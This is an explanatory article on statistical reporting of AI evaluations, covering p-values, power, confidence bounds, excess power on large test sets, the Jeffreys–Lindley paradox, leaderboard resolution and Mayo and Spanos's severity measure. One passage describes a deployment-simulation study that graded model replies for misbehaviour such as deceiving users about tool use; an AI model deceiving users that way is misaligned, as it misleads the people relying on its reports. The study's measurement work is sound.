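# Severity-based reporting of AI evaluation results

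## An evaluation score as a statistical test

In an AI evaluation, a developer or an outside tester gives an AI system a large set of questions, prompts or tasks, grades each response, and reports a summary figure, such as the share of correct answers or the share of responses that broke a safety rule. Often the system should also meet a standard, and someone has to judge whether the figure comes close enough to it. Severity-based reporting expresses that judgement by stating which sizes of departure from the standard the data have tested well enough to infer or to rule out. It applies to AI evaluation an idea that the philosopher Deborah Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos developed for statistical tests in general. The idea matters most for very large evaluations, because there the usual tests detect gaps too small to matter in practice.

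Many published scores come with no statistics at all. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a paper introducing a software library for analysing evaluations, describes the dominant practice as reporting one accuracy figure per model and declaring the higher one better. An evaluation is really an experiment, Chandrahas argues, and its score is a noisy estimate of something that nobody observes directly. Chandrahas took the published accuracies of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of 14,042 questions, and tested the gaps between neighbours in the ranking. Three of the eight gaps, between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points wide, were small enough for chance to account for them once Chandrahas had allowed for the 36 comparisons that the ranking implies. (Three is an upper bound. Only overall accuracies were public, so Chandrahas could not compare the models question by question, which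 would have been a sharper test.)

A common worry about scores is that a gap that looks real may be noise. A much larger evaluation can also show a gap that is probably real but may be too small to matter.

### A target of 2.0%

Suppose the target is for a system to fail on no more than 2.0% of the requests it receives. The arithmetic is the same whether a failure is a wrong answer or a leaked password. Testers give the system 100,000 test items, each a single question, prompt or task, and it fails on 2,100 of them, an observed failure rate of 2.1%.

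The testers want to know the true rate, meaning the share of failures over the whole population of requests from which the items came. They cannot observe it, so they also cannot observe the discrepancy, which is the gap between the target and the true rate. Their estimate of the discrepancy is the observed gap of 0.1 percentage points.

Before the test, the people who must decide about the system also agree on a margin, which is the smallest discrepancy that would change their decision. They set it at 0.5 percentage points, which means a true rate of 2.5%.

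*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works out how far a language model's observed rate might differ from its true rate by chance. It separates the variation due to which questions happened to be in the evaluation set from the variation in the model's own answers, which can differ when it is asked the same question twice. When every item is scored pass or fail, one formula covers both.

Score each item 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If the system fails with probability p, the average score is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², and this simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent items add up, so the average of n items has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one. For a system exactly on target it is

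√(0.02 × 0.98 / 100,000) ≈ 0.000443, or about 0.044 percentage points.

A system that truly fails 2.0% of the time will produce about 2,000 failures in 100,000 items, with a standard deviation of about 44. The testers counted 2,100 failures.

### Rejecting the target

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the data might count against. Here it is that the true rate is exactly 2.0%. The test then measures the excess of failures in standard errors:

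z = (0.021 − 0.020) / 0.000443 ≈ 2.26

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives this formula for the same problem with defective parts in factories, on the engineering handbook page *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?* The next step treats z as following the bell-shaped normal curve, which is an approximation. NIST's rule of thumb is that the approximation needs at least five expected failures and five expected passes, and the example has 2,000 and 98,000. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against the approximation for small, specialised evaluations but accepts it for benchmarks with thousands of items.

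Under the normal curve, a value of 2.26 or more occurs about 1.2% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.012. This is the probability of a result at least as far from the target as the observed one if the system met the target exactly. The test is one-sided because only an excess of failures would count against the system.

People often misread this number. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misinterpretations of p-values and related statistics, and the first is to take the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.012 does not mean there is a 1.2% chance that the system meets its target, because the calculation assumes that it does. The calculation also assumes the rest of the statistical model, and Greenland and colleagues point out that a small p-value cannot show which of the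 assumptions is wrong.

Testers choose a significance level before they see the data. If the p-value is at or below that level, they reject the null hypothesis and call the result statistically significant. At the common level of 5%, they would reject the target if they saw at least 2,073 failures, so 2,100 is enough. At 1%, they would need 2,103, so 2,100 would fall just short. If they chose the level after seeing the result, they could get either verdict by picking one of these levels.

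Such a rule can make two kinds of error. A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means faulting a system that meets its target. The significance level caps the rate of this error at 5% over many repetitions with systems exactly on target. A Type II error is failing to reject a false null hypothesis, which here means passing a system that misses its target.

Whether a Type I or a Type II error does the harm depends on how the testers set up the null hypothesis. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on certifying language models with imperfect AI graders, reverses the null hypothesis used in the example. Its null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at or above the threshold, and a model is certified only if the data reject this. A Type I error then means certifying an unreliable model, and a Type II error means failing to certify a reliable one.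 With a threshold of 2.0%, a system with an observed failure rate of 2.1% could not be certified under this rule. The example starts from the assumption that the system meets the threshold, but the system is still judged to have failed.

Power is the probability that a test rejects the target when a stated discrepancy is present. The probability of a Type II error is whatever remains up to 100%. Power has no single value for a test, since it depends on the discrepancy one has in mind. For 100,000 items and a 5% significance level, the same arithmetic gives:

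| True failure rate | Discrepancy (percentage points) | Chance that the test rejects the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00% | 0 | 5% |
| 2.05% | 0.05 | 31% |
| 2.10% | 0.10 | 73% |
| 2.20% | 0.20 | 99.7% |
| 2.50% | 0.50 (the margin) | practically 100% |

Testers mostly use power to plan evaluations. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends calculating in advance how many cases a study comparing systems needs to detect a meaningful or clinically important difference. In the example, the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives about 7,400 items for a 90% chance of detecting a discrepancy of 0.5 points, and the testers have more than thirteen times that many.

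Power is less useful once the results are in. It is a property of the rejection rule, which the testers set beforehand, so it would be the same whether they counted 2,100 failures or 3,000. Mayo and Cox (2006) make this point in *Frequentist Statistics as a Theory of Inductive Inference* when they look for a measure that depends on the observed data.

A confidence bound does depend on the data. It comes from running the test against many possible target rates instead of one and keeping those the test does not reject. The 95% lower confidence bound is the lowest true rate that a one-sided 5% test would not reject. A shortcut is to take the standard error at the observed rate, √(0.021 × 0.979 / 100,000) ≈ 0.045 percentage points, and subtract 1.645 standard errors from 2.1%, which gives about 2.03%. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 5% of the time. Adding the same amount gives a 95%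 upper bound of about 2.17%. NIST's *Confidence intervals* describes a method that solves for the bounds exactly as the test defines them, and with this many items the two methods differ by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

Together the two bounds form a 90% confidence interval, since each leaves out 5%. As with the p-value, the percentage describes the procedure. Over many valid repetitions, 95% of lower bounds computed this way would fall below the true rate. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being above 2.03% in this case, which Greenland and colleagues also list as a misinterpretation.

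### The assumption behind the arithmetic

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that the items are drawn independently and at random from the population the testers want to draw conclusions about. Independence means that whether the system fails on one item doesn't affect whether it fails on another.

Miller supposes that the questions in an evaluation were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population of questions. Feng and colleagues build the same assumption into their certification test. Some uses of a score don't need this assumption. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement about statistical models for AI benchmarks, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on exactly the items in the set, from generalized accuracy, performance across the broader universe of similar items. Someone who cares only about benchmark accuracy doesn't need to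 assume the items were sampled at random, though the system's answers still vary randomly. The 2.0% target is a claim about generalized performance, because it concerns requests in general, and the 100,000 items are a sample of them.

Some evaluations sample directly from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) drew user messages uniformly from eligible ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply, given the conversation up to that point. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the researchers applied the same grading to real traffic and compared the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Few testers ever get rates from real traffic, so most have only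 the standard error to indicate how far off their results might be.

### Three questions and one score

A reader could take "2.1% failures against a target of 2.0%, p = 0.012" as the answer to whether the system meets the target exactly, how far off it is, or whether the gap matters.

The p-value bears on the first question, whether the system's failure rate is exactly 2%, and gives fairly strong evidence that it is not. This is the least interesting of the three questions, because hardly anyone would expect a real system to fail at exactly that rate. Mayo and Cox discuss the complaint that it is pointless to test a null hypothesis already known to be false. They reply that the test can still show the direction of the departure. That seems right, and it is useful here to learn that the system probably fails more than 2% of the time, but that is far from enough to make a decision.

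For the second question the confidence bounds are the better guide. They put the discrepancy somewhere around 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points.

Answering the third question requires the margin, which no amount of data can determine. The American Statistical Association's *ASA President’s Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* defends p-values as valid tools, but notes that they assess results relative to sampling variation and do not necessarily measure practical significance. It recommends that anyone who needs a threshold for a decision should define it from the goals of the study and the consequences of deciding wrongly. Defining one is hard, and McKinney and colleagues note that in medicine the acceptable thresholds for many metrics are still being worked out.

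An example in NIST's handbook shows how much statistical and practical significance can differ. A factory changes how it processes silicon wafers, tests 200 of them, and finds 26 defective, or 13% against a historical 10%. The three-point gap is thirty times the gap in the AI example, but z is only 1.41, so the test does not reject. NIST concludes that the new process may be worse, but that it would take more evidence to say so. The AI system is rejected for being a tenth of a point over its target because the testers ran 100,000 items. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) gives the general rule that, with enough data or precise enough measurements, even a minute effect can yield a small p-value.

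Mayo and Cox briefly discuss tests that are too sensitive in this sense. If a p-value as small as the one observed would be probable even with a discrepancy below some size, it is no evidence of a discrepancy above that size. This applies to the example, where a system with a true rate of 2.3%, well inside the margin, would yield a p-value of 0.012 or less almost every time.

The testers fixed a significance level of 5% and a margin of 0.5 points in advance. The p-value is below 5%, so under their own rule they must reject the target, even though the observed gap is only 0.1 points, a fifth of the margin.

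## Why large evaluation sets reject trivial departures, and how often AI evaluations are that large

The testers' formula for z shows why the number of items matters so much. With n for that number, the formula is the same as

z = √n × (observed rate − 0.02) / √(0.02 × 0.98) = √n × (observed rate − 0.02) / 0.14

For a given excess, z grows with the square root of n. If the testers ran a hundred times as many items and saw the same failure rate, z would be ten times as large, even though the system had not changed.

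| Items | z if the observed rate is 2.1% | One-sided p-value | Discrepancy detected with 80% power (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 1.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 2.26 | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.14 | 0.0000000000005 | 0.04 |

The last column uses a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, which is stricter than the testers' own 5% and matches the upper half of the usual two-sided 5% test. To reject at this level, the observed rate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above the target. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true rate has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher. The detectable discrepancy is therefore 2.80 standard errors, or 2.80 × 0.14/√n. (This keeps the standard error at its value for a system exactly on target. The standard error rises a little with the failure rate, and allowing for that would lift the figure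 for 1,000 items to about 1.35.)

The margin of 0.5 points falls between the first two rows. The detectable discrepancy equals the margin at about 6,200 items. A test with far fewer items will often miss a departure that matters, and one with far more will reliably detect departures too small to matter. The detectable discrepancy has no lower limit, and about 15 million items would be enough to detect a departure of a hundredth of a point.

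### From teacups to 200,000 observations

The statistician Ronald Fisher described this effect in 1935 and regarded it as an advantage. *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), a reprint of the passage, concerns a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She has to sort eight cups, four of each kind. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so a guesser would get them all right one time in 70, and a perfect score is significant at the 5% level. If she misidentifies one cup of each kind, her result is not significant, because a guesser would do at least that well in 17 cases out of 70, or 24%. With twelve cups, six of each kind, she can make the same mistake and still reach significance, because a guesser would do at least that well in only 37 cases out of 924, or 4%.

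Fisher concluded that a larger experiment is "more sensitive" and can detect a "quantitatively smaller departure from the null hypothesis". He thought an experiment was more valuable whenever it made the null hypothesis easier to disprove. That is hard to dispute for his tea-tasting experiment, because nobody will drink enough cups for the test to detect trivial departures.

In 1938, Joseph Berkson considered much larger samples, of around 200,000 observations. Spanos (2023), in *Revisiting the Large n (Sample Size) Problem*, quotes him as saying that with so many observations, the p-value of a chi-square test, a standard check of how well data fit a hypothesis, "will be small beyond any usual limit of significance". Berkson concluded that if the result is known before anyone looks at the data, "it is no test at all". In the running example, 200,000 items with the same 2.1% failure rate would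 give a z of about 3.2 and a p-value of 0.0007.

Berkson returned to the subject in 1942 with an example from one of Fisher's own books, a test of whether a biological relationship followed a straight line. The test firmly rejected the straight line, but Berkson thought the graph looked as straight as anyone could expect of biological material. Fisher replied that Berkson was putting his subjective impressions above an objective test. Spanos considers the example a poor choice because it tested an assumption of the statistical model instead of a quantity within the model. He thinks it let Fisher dismiss the wider issue until the late 1950s. Still, Berkson seems to have had a point. Whether a line is straight enough depends on what it will be used for, and neither man had said how much curvature would matter.

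Lehmann (1958), in *Significance Level and Power*, objected that the textbook habit of fixing the significance level at 1% or 5% leaves the power "to the mercy of the experiment". People justify the habit by saying that a Type I error, rejecting a true null hypothesis, is more serious than a Type II error. Lehmann pointed out that if the sample is large enough, a fixed level makes Type II errors much rarer than Type I errors, which contradicts that justification.

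The running example is an extreme case. At the 5% level, the testers will fault one in twenty systems that are exactly on target, while the probability that they pass a system that misses the target by the full margin is far below one in a quadrillion. A safety team is very unlikely to choose that ratio on purpose. Lehmann suggested tying the two error rates together, one of several remedies that a later section compares with severity.

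### The excess power objection

The excess power objection builds on these complaints to argue against significance tests on very large samples. Given enough items, a test will reject for any real discrepancy, however small. Real systems almost never perform exactly at a round-number target, so whether testers get a rejection depends largely on how many items their budget allows. Such a result is little help to someone deciding whether to release the system.

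The first step is mathematical, and the second is an assumption, though a safe one for something like a failure rate. Large samples don't create discrepancies. If a system's true failure rate were exactly 2.0%, a test of that rate at the 5% level would reject it about 5% of the time, whether it used a thousand items or a billion.

The testers are still better off with more data. An observed rate of 2.1% on 1,000 items would have given a 90% confidence interval from about 1.4% to 2.8%, so the true rate could be on either side of the margin. With 100,000 items the interval runs from 2.03% to 2.17%, and the margin is far outside it. The larger sample therefore shows that the system is within the margin, which is what matters for the decision, but a report that says only "reject" leaves this out.

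Spanos goes further and says that significance at conventional levels will often be "spurious" once a sample exceeds 10,000. In one of his cases, an economic study with 24.7 million observations, a coefficient of 0.004 had a standard error of 0.002 and a p-value of 0.045. With the same estimates and fewer than about 24 million observations, the coefficient would not have been significant. But "spurious" seems the wrong word for the running example, because the system probably does miss its target, though by too little to matter.

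When two evaluations give the same p-value, the one with the larger sample indicates a smaller discrepancy. Suppose one evaluation finds 232 failures in 10,000 items and another finds 20,316 in 1,000,000. Both p-values are between 0.011 and 0.012, but the observed excess is 0.32 percentage points in the smaller evaluation and only 0.03 in the larger one. Mayo calls the opposite reading the "Mountains out of Molehills Fallacy". *Excursion 4 Tour II*, a summary of part of her work on severe testing, defines it as taking a rejection at a given level to show a greater discrepancy because the sample was larger. Critics who raise the excess power objection blame the test for this confusion, while Mayo blames the interpretation, which she thinks should take the sample size into account.

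### Seventy to one in favour of a rejected target

Dennis Lindley showed that a large sample can also make frequentist and Bayesian methods disagree. Frequentist methods, which include significance tests, do not assign probabilities to hypotheses, whereas Bayesian methods give each hypothesis a prior probability before the data and a posterior probability after them. Lindley's *A Statistical Paradox* (1957) gave an example in which a result is significant at the 5% level while the null hypothesis has a posterior probability of 95%. In a simple version of the problem, where the two hypotheses have even prior odds and the prior under the alternative is as spread out as the individual observations, this takes about 16,800 observations, not many more than some AI benchmarks have. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox because Harold Jeffreys had already set out the facts in 1939,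 as *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) recounts.

The running example shows the same conflict. One hypothesis is that the true failure rate is exactly 2.0%, and the alternative is that it is some other rate. Suppose the alternative has a uniform prior, meaning that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally probable in advance.

If the rate is exactly 2.0%, the probability of getting exactly 2,100 failures in 100,000 items is about 0.00071, or one in 1,400. Under the uniform prior every count from 0 to 100,000 is equally probable, so the probability of 2,100 is one in 100,001. The ratio of these two probabilities, the Bayes factor, is about 71 in favour of "exactly 2.0%", although the p-value is 0.012. Someone who began with even odds would now think it 98.6% probable that the system is exactly on target.

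Both calculations are correct. The p-value measures how badly the data fit a rate of 2.0%, and they fit it fairly badly. The Bayes factor compares that fit with the fit of the alternative, which is much worse on average, because the uniform prior puts nearly all its probability on rates such as 40% or 90%. No one who had worked with the system would have considered these. A narrower prior changes the result:

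| Where the alternative puts the true rate | What the data favour |
|---|---|
| Evenly from 0% to 100% | Exactly 2.0%, by 71 to 1 |
| Evenly from 0% to 10% | Exactly 2.0%, by 7 to 1 |
| Evenly from 1.5% to 2.5% | The alternative, by 1.4 to 1 |
| Evenly from 2.0% to 2.5% | The alternative, by 2.8 to 1 |
| Exactly 2.1% | The alternative, by 12 to 1 |

When an alternative spreads its probability evenly over a range that comfortably covers the observed rate, the Bayes factor is about 71 times the width of that range, where the full range of possible rates has width 1. The Bayes factor therefore crosses 1, and the favored hypothesis changes, when the range is about 1.4 percentage points wide. The last row shows the strongest support the data can give any alternative, since it puts all the probability on the rate that fits the data best. A p-value of 0.012 can look like stronger evidence than 12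 to 1.

So the figure of 70 to 1 depends heavily on the prior, and a developer with any experience of similar systems would have little reason to choose the uniform one. But the paradox also concerns sample size. Lovric (2025) complains that statisticians confuse two results. In one, the data stay fixed and the prior becomes wider, as in the table. In the other, which is Lindley's, the sample grows at a fixed significance level. If z stays at 2.26 and the prior stays uniform, the Bayes factor for the target grows with the square root of n, from about 7 at 1,000 items to 70 at 100,000 and over 200 at a million. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* notes that this growth has no limit for almost any choice of prior. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs exceptions, priors that express complete indifference to the sample size and so remove the dependence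 on n.

In a real evaluation, z wouldn't stay the same as the sample grew. If the system truly fails 2.1% of the time, testers can expect about 21,000 failures in a million items. With the same uniform prior, the Bayes factor then shifts to almost 30 million to 1 against the target. The significance test also rejects the target, with a z of 7.1. Yet the excess is still a fifth of the margin. A Bayesian test of "exactly 2.0%" therefore still has the excess power problem, but at a larger sample size.

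Berger and Sellke (1987) list two complaints about p-values separately. The first, which they trace to Berkson, is that a p-value can be tiny when the difference is practically nil. The second is that p-values can conflict with posterior probabilities. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wijayatunga, 2025) connects the two by describing the paradox as a conflict between statistical and practical significance, which arises because people use a single exact value to stand in for a small range of acceptable ones. This fits the running example well, since nobody would care about the difference between 2.00% and 2.01%.

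*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) points out that replacing the exact null value with a small interval does not materially affect the paradox. Here "small" would mean small compared with the standard error of 0.044 points. If the interval were as wide as the margin, the Bayesian and frequentist answers would hardly differ on whether the system is within the margin, because the observed rate is about eight standard errors below 2.5%.

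### Leaderboards with too few items

Many of the best-known public AI benchmarks have between a few hundred and about fourteen thousand items, and testers often use them to compare models that perform similarly. The usual problem with these comparisons is too little statistical power to detect a difference.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured this on two public leaderboards using paired tests, which suit models that answer the same questions. A paired test takes the difference between the two models' scores on each item. Similar models tend to get the same items right, so these differences vary less than the scores do, and the test can detect a smaller gap. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. Across the 40 comparisons on the first leaderboard,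 pairing cut the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15 compared with the unpaired formula in Miller's paper.

For each pair of models, Kotawala calculated how many items it would take to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power at a two-sided 5% level:

required items = (2.80 × standard deviation of the paired differences / observed gap)²

A gap is "unresolved" if the benchmark has fewer items than this number. For a single pair, resolving a gap requires a z of 2.80 instead of 1.96, so an unresolved gap can still be statistically significant. Kotawala acknowledges that the measure adds no information to the p-value for a single pair, but thinks it is easier to interpret and to combine across a whole leaderboard.

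The first set of results came from version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. Kotawala compared five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, which gave 40 comparisons. Eleven were unresolved. These were all seven comparisons with a gap of up to 2 percentage points and four of the ten with a gap between 2 and 5 points. All 23 comparisons with larger gaps were resolved. Correcting for making 40 comparisons at once raised the number unresolved to 14.

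In one comparison, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B scored 0.46 points apart on HellaSwag, a 10,042-item test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. The gap was significant at the 0.05 level under the usual large-sample version of McNemar's test (p = 0.049) but not under the exact version (p = 0.054). By Kotawala's measure, the benchmark had about half the items it needed.

The second set came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam of 12,032 questions. Kotawala compared adjacent models in the leaderboard's top ten, and four of the nine pairs were unresolved. The count rose to six when Kotawala allowed for correlation between results within a subject, which makes the questions less informative than the same number of independent ones.

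The fourth- and fifth-ranked models were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect. But much of the gap came from particular subjects, and the adjustment raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark has. The adjustment relies on only 14 subjects, so Kotawala resampled them and found five or six unresolved pairs in 99.9% of the resamples. The result also depends on how the questions are grouped. Splitting each subject in half left five pairs unresolved, and grouping questions by difficulty left all nine pairs unresolved. Kotawala presents the exercise as a sensitivity analysis, which seems appropriate.

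Kotawala's formula alone can't show that MMLU-Pro should be larger, because it uses the observed gap and doesn't include a margin for differences too small to matter. The sixth- and seventh-ranked models are 0.08 points apart, and resolving that gap would take more than ten million questions after the subject adjustment. An evaluation that large would have excess power. All four pairs that were unresolved before the adjustment had gaps of less than one point. If one point is the smallest difference that would affect someone's choice of model, those four pairs are not a concern. The two pairs that became unresolved after the adjustment are more troubling, because their gaps are 1.9 and 6.6 points.

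On smaller benchmarks, a gap between models must be larger to reach significance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to reach a p-value of 0.05. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers to each problem reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

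Wang also found that when models answer each question once, the standard error of the gap between two models is about the same as that of a single model's score on many benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software bugs, has 500 items. By this estimate, two models that solve about half of them need to be 4.4 points apart for the gap to be statistically significant, and two that solve about 90% need to be 2.6 points apart.

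When an AI model grades the answers, adding items may not be enough to detect small differences. If the judge consistently favours a certain system, that error is the same across the whole benchmark and does not average out. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 judgments in which nine AI judges scored up to 59 systems from 0 to 5. At the usual number of items, the smallest detectable difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points.

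One of the nine judges was deliberately weak, and reliability was better with the six current-generation judges. It was better still when a judge only had to choose between two answers, though an answer then won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. For pointwise scores from a single judge, the √n formula is misleading in another way, because a test that ignores the judge's preferences will produce smaller p-values as items accumulate and may eventually detect only those preferences.

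### Where evaluations are large enough for excess power

Some evaluations are far larger than the public benchmarks. In *Spark-LLM-Eval*, Mitra (2026) describes software for running evaluations on many computers at once. Mitra says that sets of hundreds of thousands or millions of items are common when checking a model across many domains and when rerunning tests after a change to see whether anything got worse (regression testing). Mitra also mentions tracking performance for different groups of customers and testing with synthetic adversarial prompts. This is a tool builder's impression, and Mitra does not count how many organisations work this way.

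The technical barrier, at least, is low. Mitra tested the software on sets of up to 100,000 items, pooled from question answering, summarisation and instruction following, and reports that it processed more than 10,000 items a minute. A set as large as the one in the running example would take about ten minutes. The software reports the size of an effect alongside its p-value, to guard against differences that are statistically significant but trivial.

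The OpenAI deployment simulation by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues is also in this range, with about 1.3 million conversations over four releases. If they were split equally, each release would have about 325,000 conversations, enough to detect a departure of 0.07 percentage points from a 2.0% target with 80% power if the conversations are independent.

Excess power doesn't always require so many items. Power also depends on how much the results vary, and two versions of the same model may give almost identical results. In Kotawala's MMLU-Pro comparison, the scores of the third- and fourth-ranked models correlated at 0.99. The published figures imply that 12,032 questions could detect a gap of less than 0.2 points between them. For the fourth- and fifth-ranked models, whose scores correlated at only 0.46, the detectable gap was about 1.2 points. Both estimates treat the questions as independent.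 A regression test that compares a model with a slightly modified copy of itself is more like the first case. An automatic rule that blocks a release whenever the new version is significantly worse could therefore block it over differences no user would notice.

Published comparisons of models probably have too little power more often than too much. Excess power is more of a risk inside companies and in automated pipelines, where test items are easy to add and someone compares an overall rate with a fixed target or a previous version.

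The same evaluation can detect a trivial excess overall and easily miss a serious one in a single group. Suppose the testers divide their 100,000 items equally among 50 groups of customers. The overall test detects a discrepancy of 0.12 points, a quarter of the margin, with 80% power. Each group has only 2,000 items, so the discrepancy detectable within it with the same power is about 0.9 points, nearly twice the margin.

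Rare failures raise a similar difficulty. If a type of failure should occur no more than once in 10,000 requests, a system failing at exactly that rate would produce about ten failures in 100,000 items, and a system failing twice as often would produce about 20. A test at the one-sided 2.5% level needs at least 18 failures to reject, so it would miss the doubling about 30% of the time. For severe harms, the acceptable rate may be far lower, so even a very large evaluation can be too small.

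## How severity is calculated

The testers can conclude from a "reject" verdict that their system probably misses its 2.0% target, but not by how much. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, keep the ordinary significance test and add a rule for interpreting its result. Under their severity principle, data are good evidence for a claim only to the extent that the test would very probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false.

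*Error Statistics* (Mayo and Spanos, 2011) illustrates the principle with a man called George, who may have gained weight during a stay in Paris. Someone weighs him before and after on several good scales, all of which easily register the added weight when he picks up a 0.1-pound potato. None of them shows a gain. This is good evidence that George gained no more than some small amount, because a larger gain would almost certainly have shown up. The same result from a scale that could not detect changes of less than ten pounds would be very weak evidence for that claim.

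The idea goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations support a theory only if they are severe tests of it. Popper denied that passing such tests gives anyone a reason to rely on the theory in future, whereas Mayo and Spanos think it does if the tests have low error probabilities. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) explains that Mayo also tied severity to the whole procedure that produced the data, including any parts the researchers left out of their report. A developer who runs five evaluation sets and publishes only the best result has therefore tested the system less severely than the published figures suggest.

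In the formal version, a claim H passes a severe test with data x₀ if two conditions hold:

- (S-1) The data agree with H.
- (S-2) If H were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agrees less well with H.

The first condition is easy to meet. An excess of failures agrees with the claim that the system fails more than 2.0% of the time, and it points in the same direction as the claim that it fails more than 2.4% of the time. The second condition separates the two claims. Severity, or SEV, is the probability in S-2. It depends on the test, the result and the claim together, so the same 2,100 failures can test one claim severely and another hardly at all. Severity is not the probability that the claim is true; Mayo and Spanos describe it as a measure of "how well probed" a hypothesis is.

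### From the principle to a formula

Mayo and Spanos work with the average μ of normally distributed measurements that have a known standard deviation σ. The null hypothesis is that μ is no higher than some value μ₀. With n measurements, the test statistic is the distance of the sample average X̄ above μ₀, in standard errors:

d(X) = (X̄ − μ₀) / (σ/√n)

Here d(X) stands for any value that the test might give, and d(x₀) for the value that it did give.

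Suppose d(x₀) is large enough for the test to reject. The testers now want to know whether they can infer that μ is above some higher value μ₁. A smaller d would have been less favourable to this claim. If the claim is false, μ is equal to μ₁ or lower, and of all those values μ₁ itself makes a small d least probable. A calculation at μ₁ therefore gives the lowest severity that the claim could have:

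SEV(μ > μ₁) = P(d(X) ≤ d(x₀); μ₁)

The value after the semicolon is the one that the calculation assumes to be true.

If the test does not reject, the claim of interest is that μ is no higher than μ₁. A larger d would have been less favourable to it. The claim is false if μ is above μ₁, and a large d is least probable when μ is only just above, so the calculation again uses the boundary:

SEV(μ ≤ μ₁) = P(d(X) > d(x₀); μ₁)

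If the true average is μ₁, sample averages follow a normal curve centred on μ₁ with a standard error of σ/√n. For an observed average x̄, the first severity is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of (x̄ − μ₁)/(σ/√n), and the second is the area to the right, so the two add up to 1.

The target μ₀ no longer appears in the calculation. It affects whether the test rejects, and so which claims the testers look at first, but not the severity of a given claim. Severity equals one minus the p-value from a fresh test of μ₁, so *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) derives it from p-value functions, which also ties severity closely to confidence bounds.

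*Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) gives an example. A researcher tests whether a population's average score is above 100, collects 100 scores and finds an average of 103. The claim that the true average is above 101 has a severity of 0.91, but the claim that it is above 103 has a severity of only 0.5. A sample average falls below the true average half the time, so the claim that the true average exceeds the observed average always has a severity of 0.5.

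### The version for failure counts

Test items that pass or fail need a slightly different calculation. If each of n independent items has the same probability p₁ of failing, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution. With k observed failures,

SEV(rate > p₁) = P(k or fewer failures; p₁) = Σ C(n, j) p₁ʲ (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k

SEV(rate ≤ p₁) = P(more than k failures; p₁) = 1 − SEV(rate > p₁)

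where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j items fail. A spreadsheet's cumulative binomial function does the sum in one step. When the counts are large, the area under the normal curve to the left of (k − np₁)/√(np₁(1 − p₁)) is close enough. The standard deviation in this expression uses p₁ instead of the target, because p₁ is the rate that the calculation assumes.

Counts, unlike averages, pose a problem with ties, because a repeat of the test could give exactly k failures again. The first formula treats this tie as less favourable to the claim, although it is equally favourable. In the running example, a tie adds less than 0.01 to any severity. It can add much more when there are few failures, so careful evaluators would report how they treated ties.

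A tester would go through these steps:

1. Agree on the target, the significance level and the margin before seeing any data.
2. Run the test, and note the number of items n, the number of failures k and whether the test rejects the target.
3. Choose a rate p₁. After a rejection, start with the claim that the true rate is above p₁. Otherwise, start with the claim that it is at most p₁.
4. Calculate the probability of k or fewer failures if the true rate were exactly p₁. This is the severity of "above p₁", and one minus it is the severity of "at most p₁".
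5. Repeat this for several values of p₁, including the edge of the margin.

To calculate the severity of the claim that the system in the running example fails more than 2.05% of the time, the testers first assume a failure rate of exactly 2.05%. They would then expect 2,050 failures in 100,000 items, with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.0205 × 0.9795) ≈ 44.8. They counted 2,100 failures, which is 50 more than expected, or 1.12 standard deviations. About 87% of the area under the normal curve lies to the left of 1.12, so the severity is 0.87.

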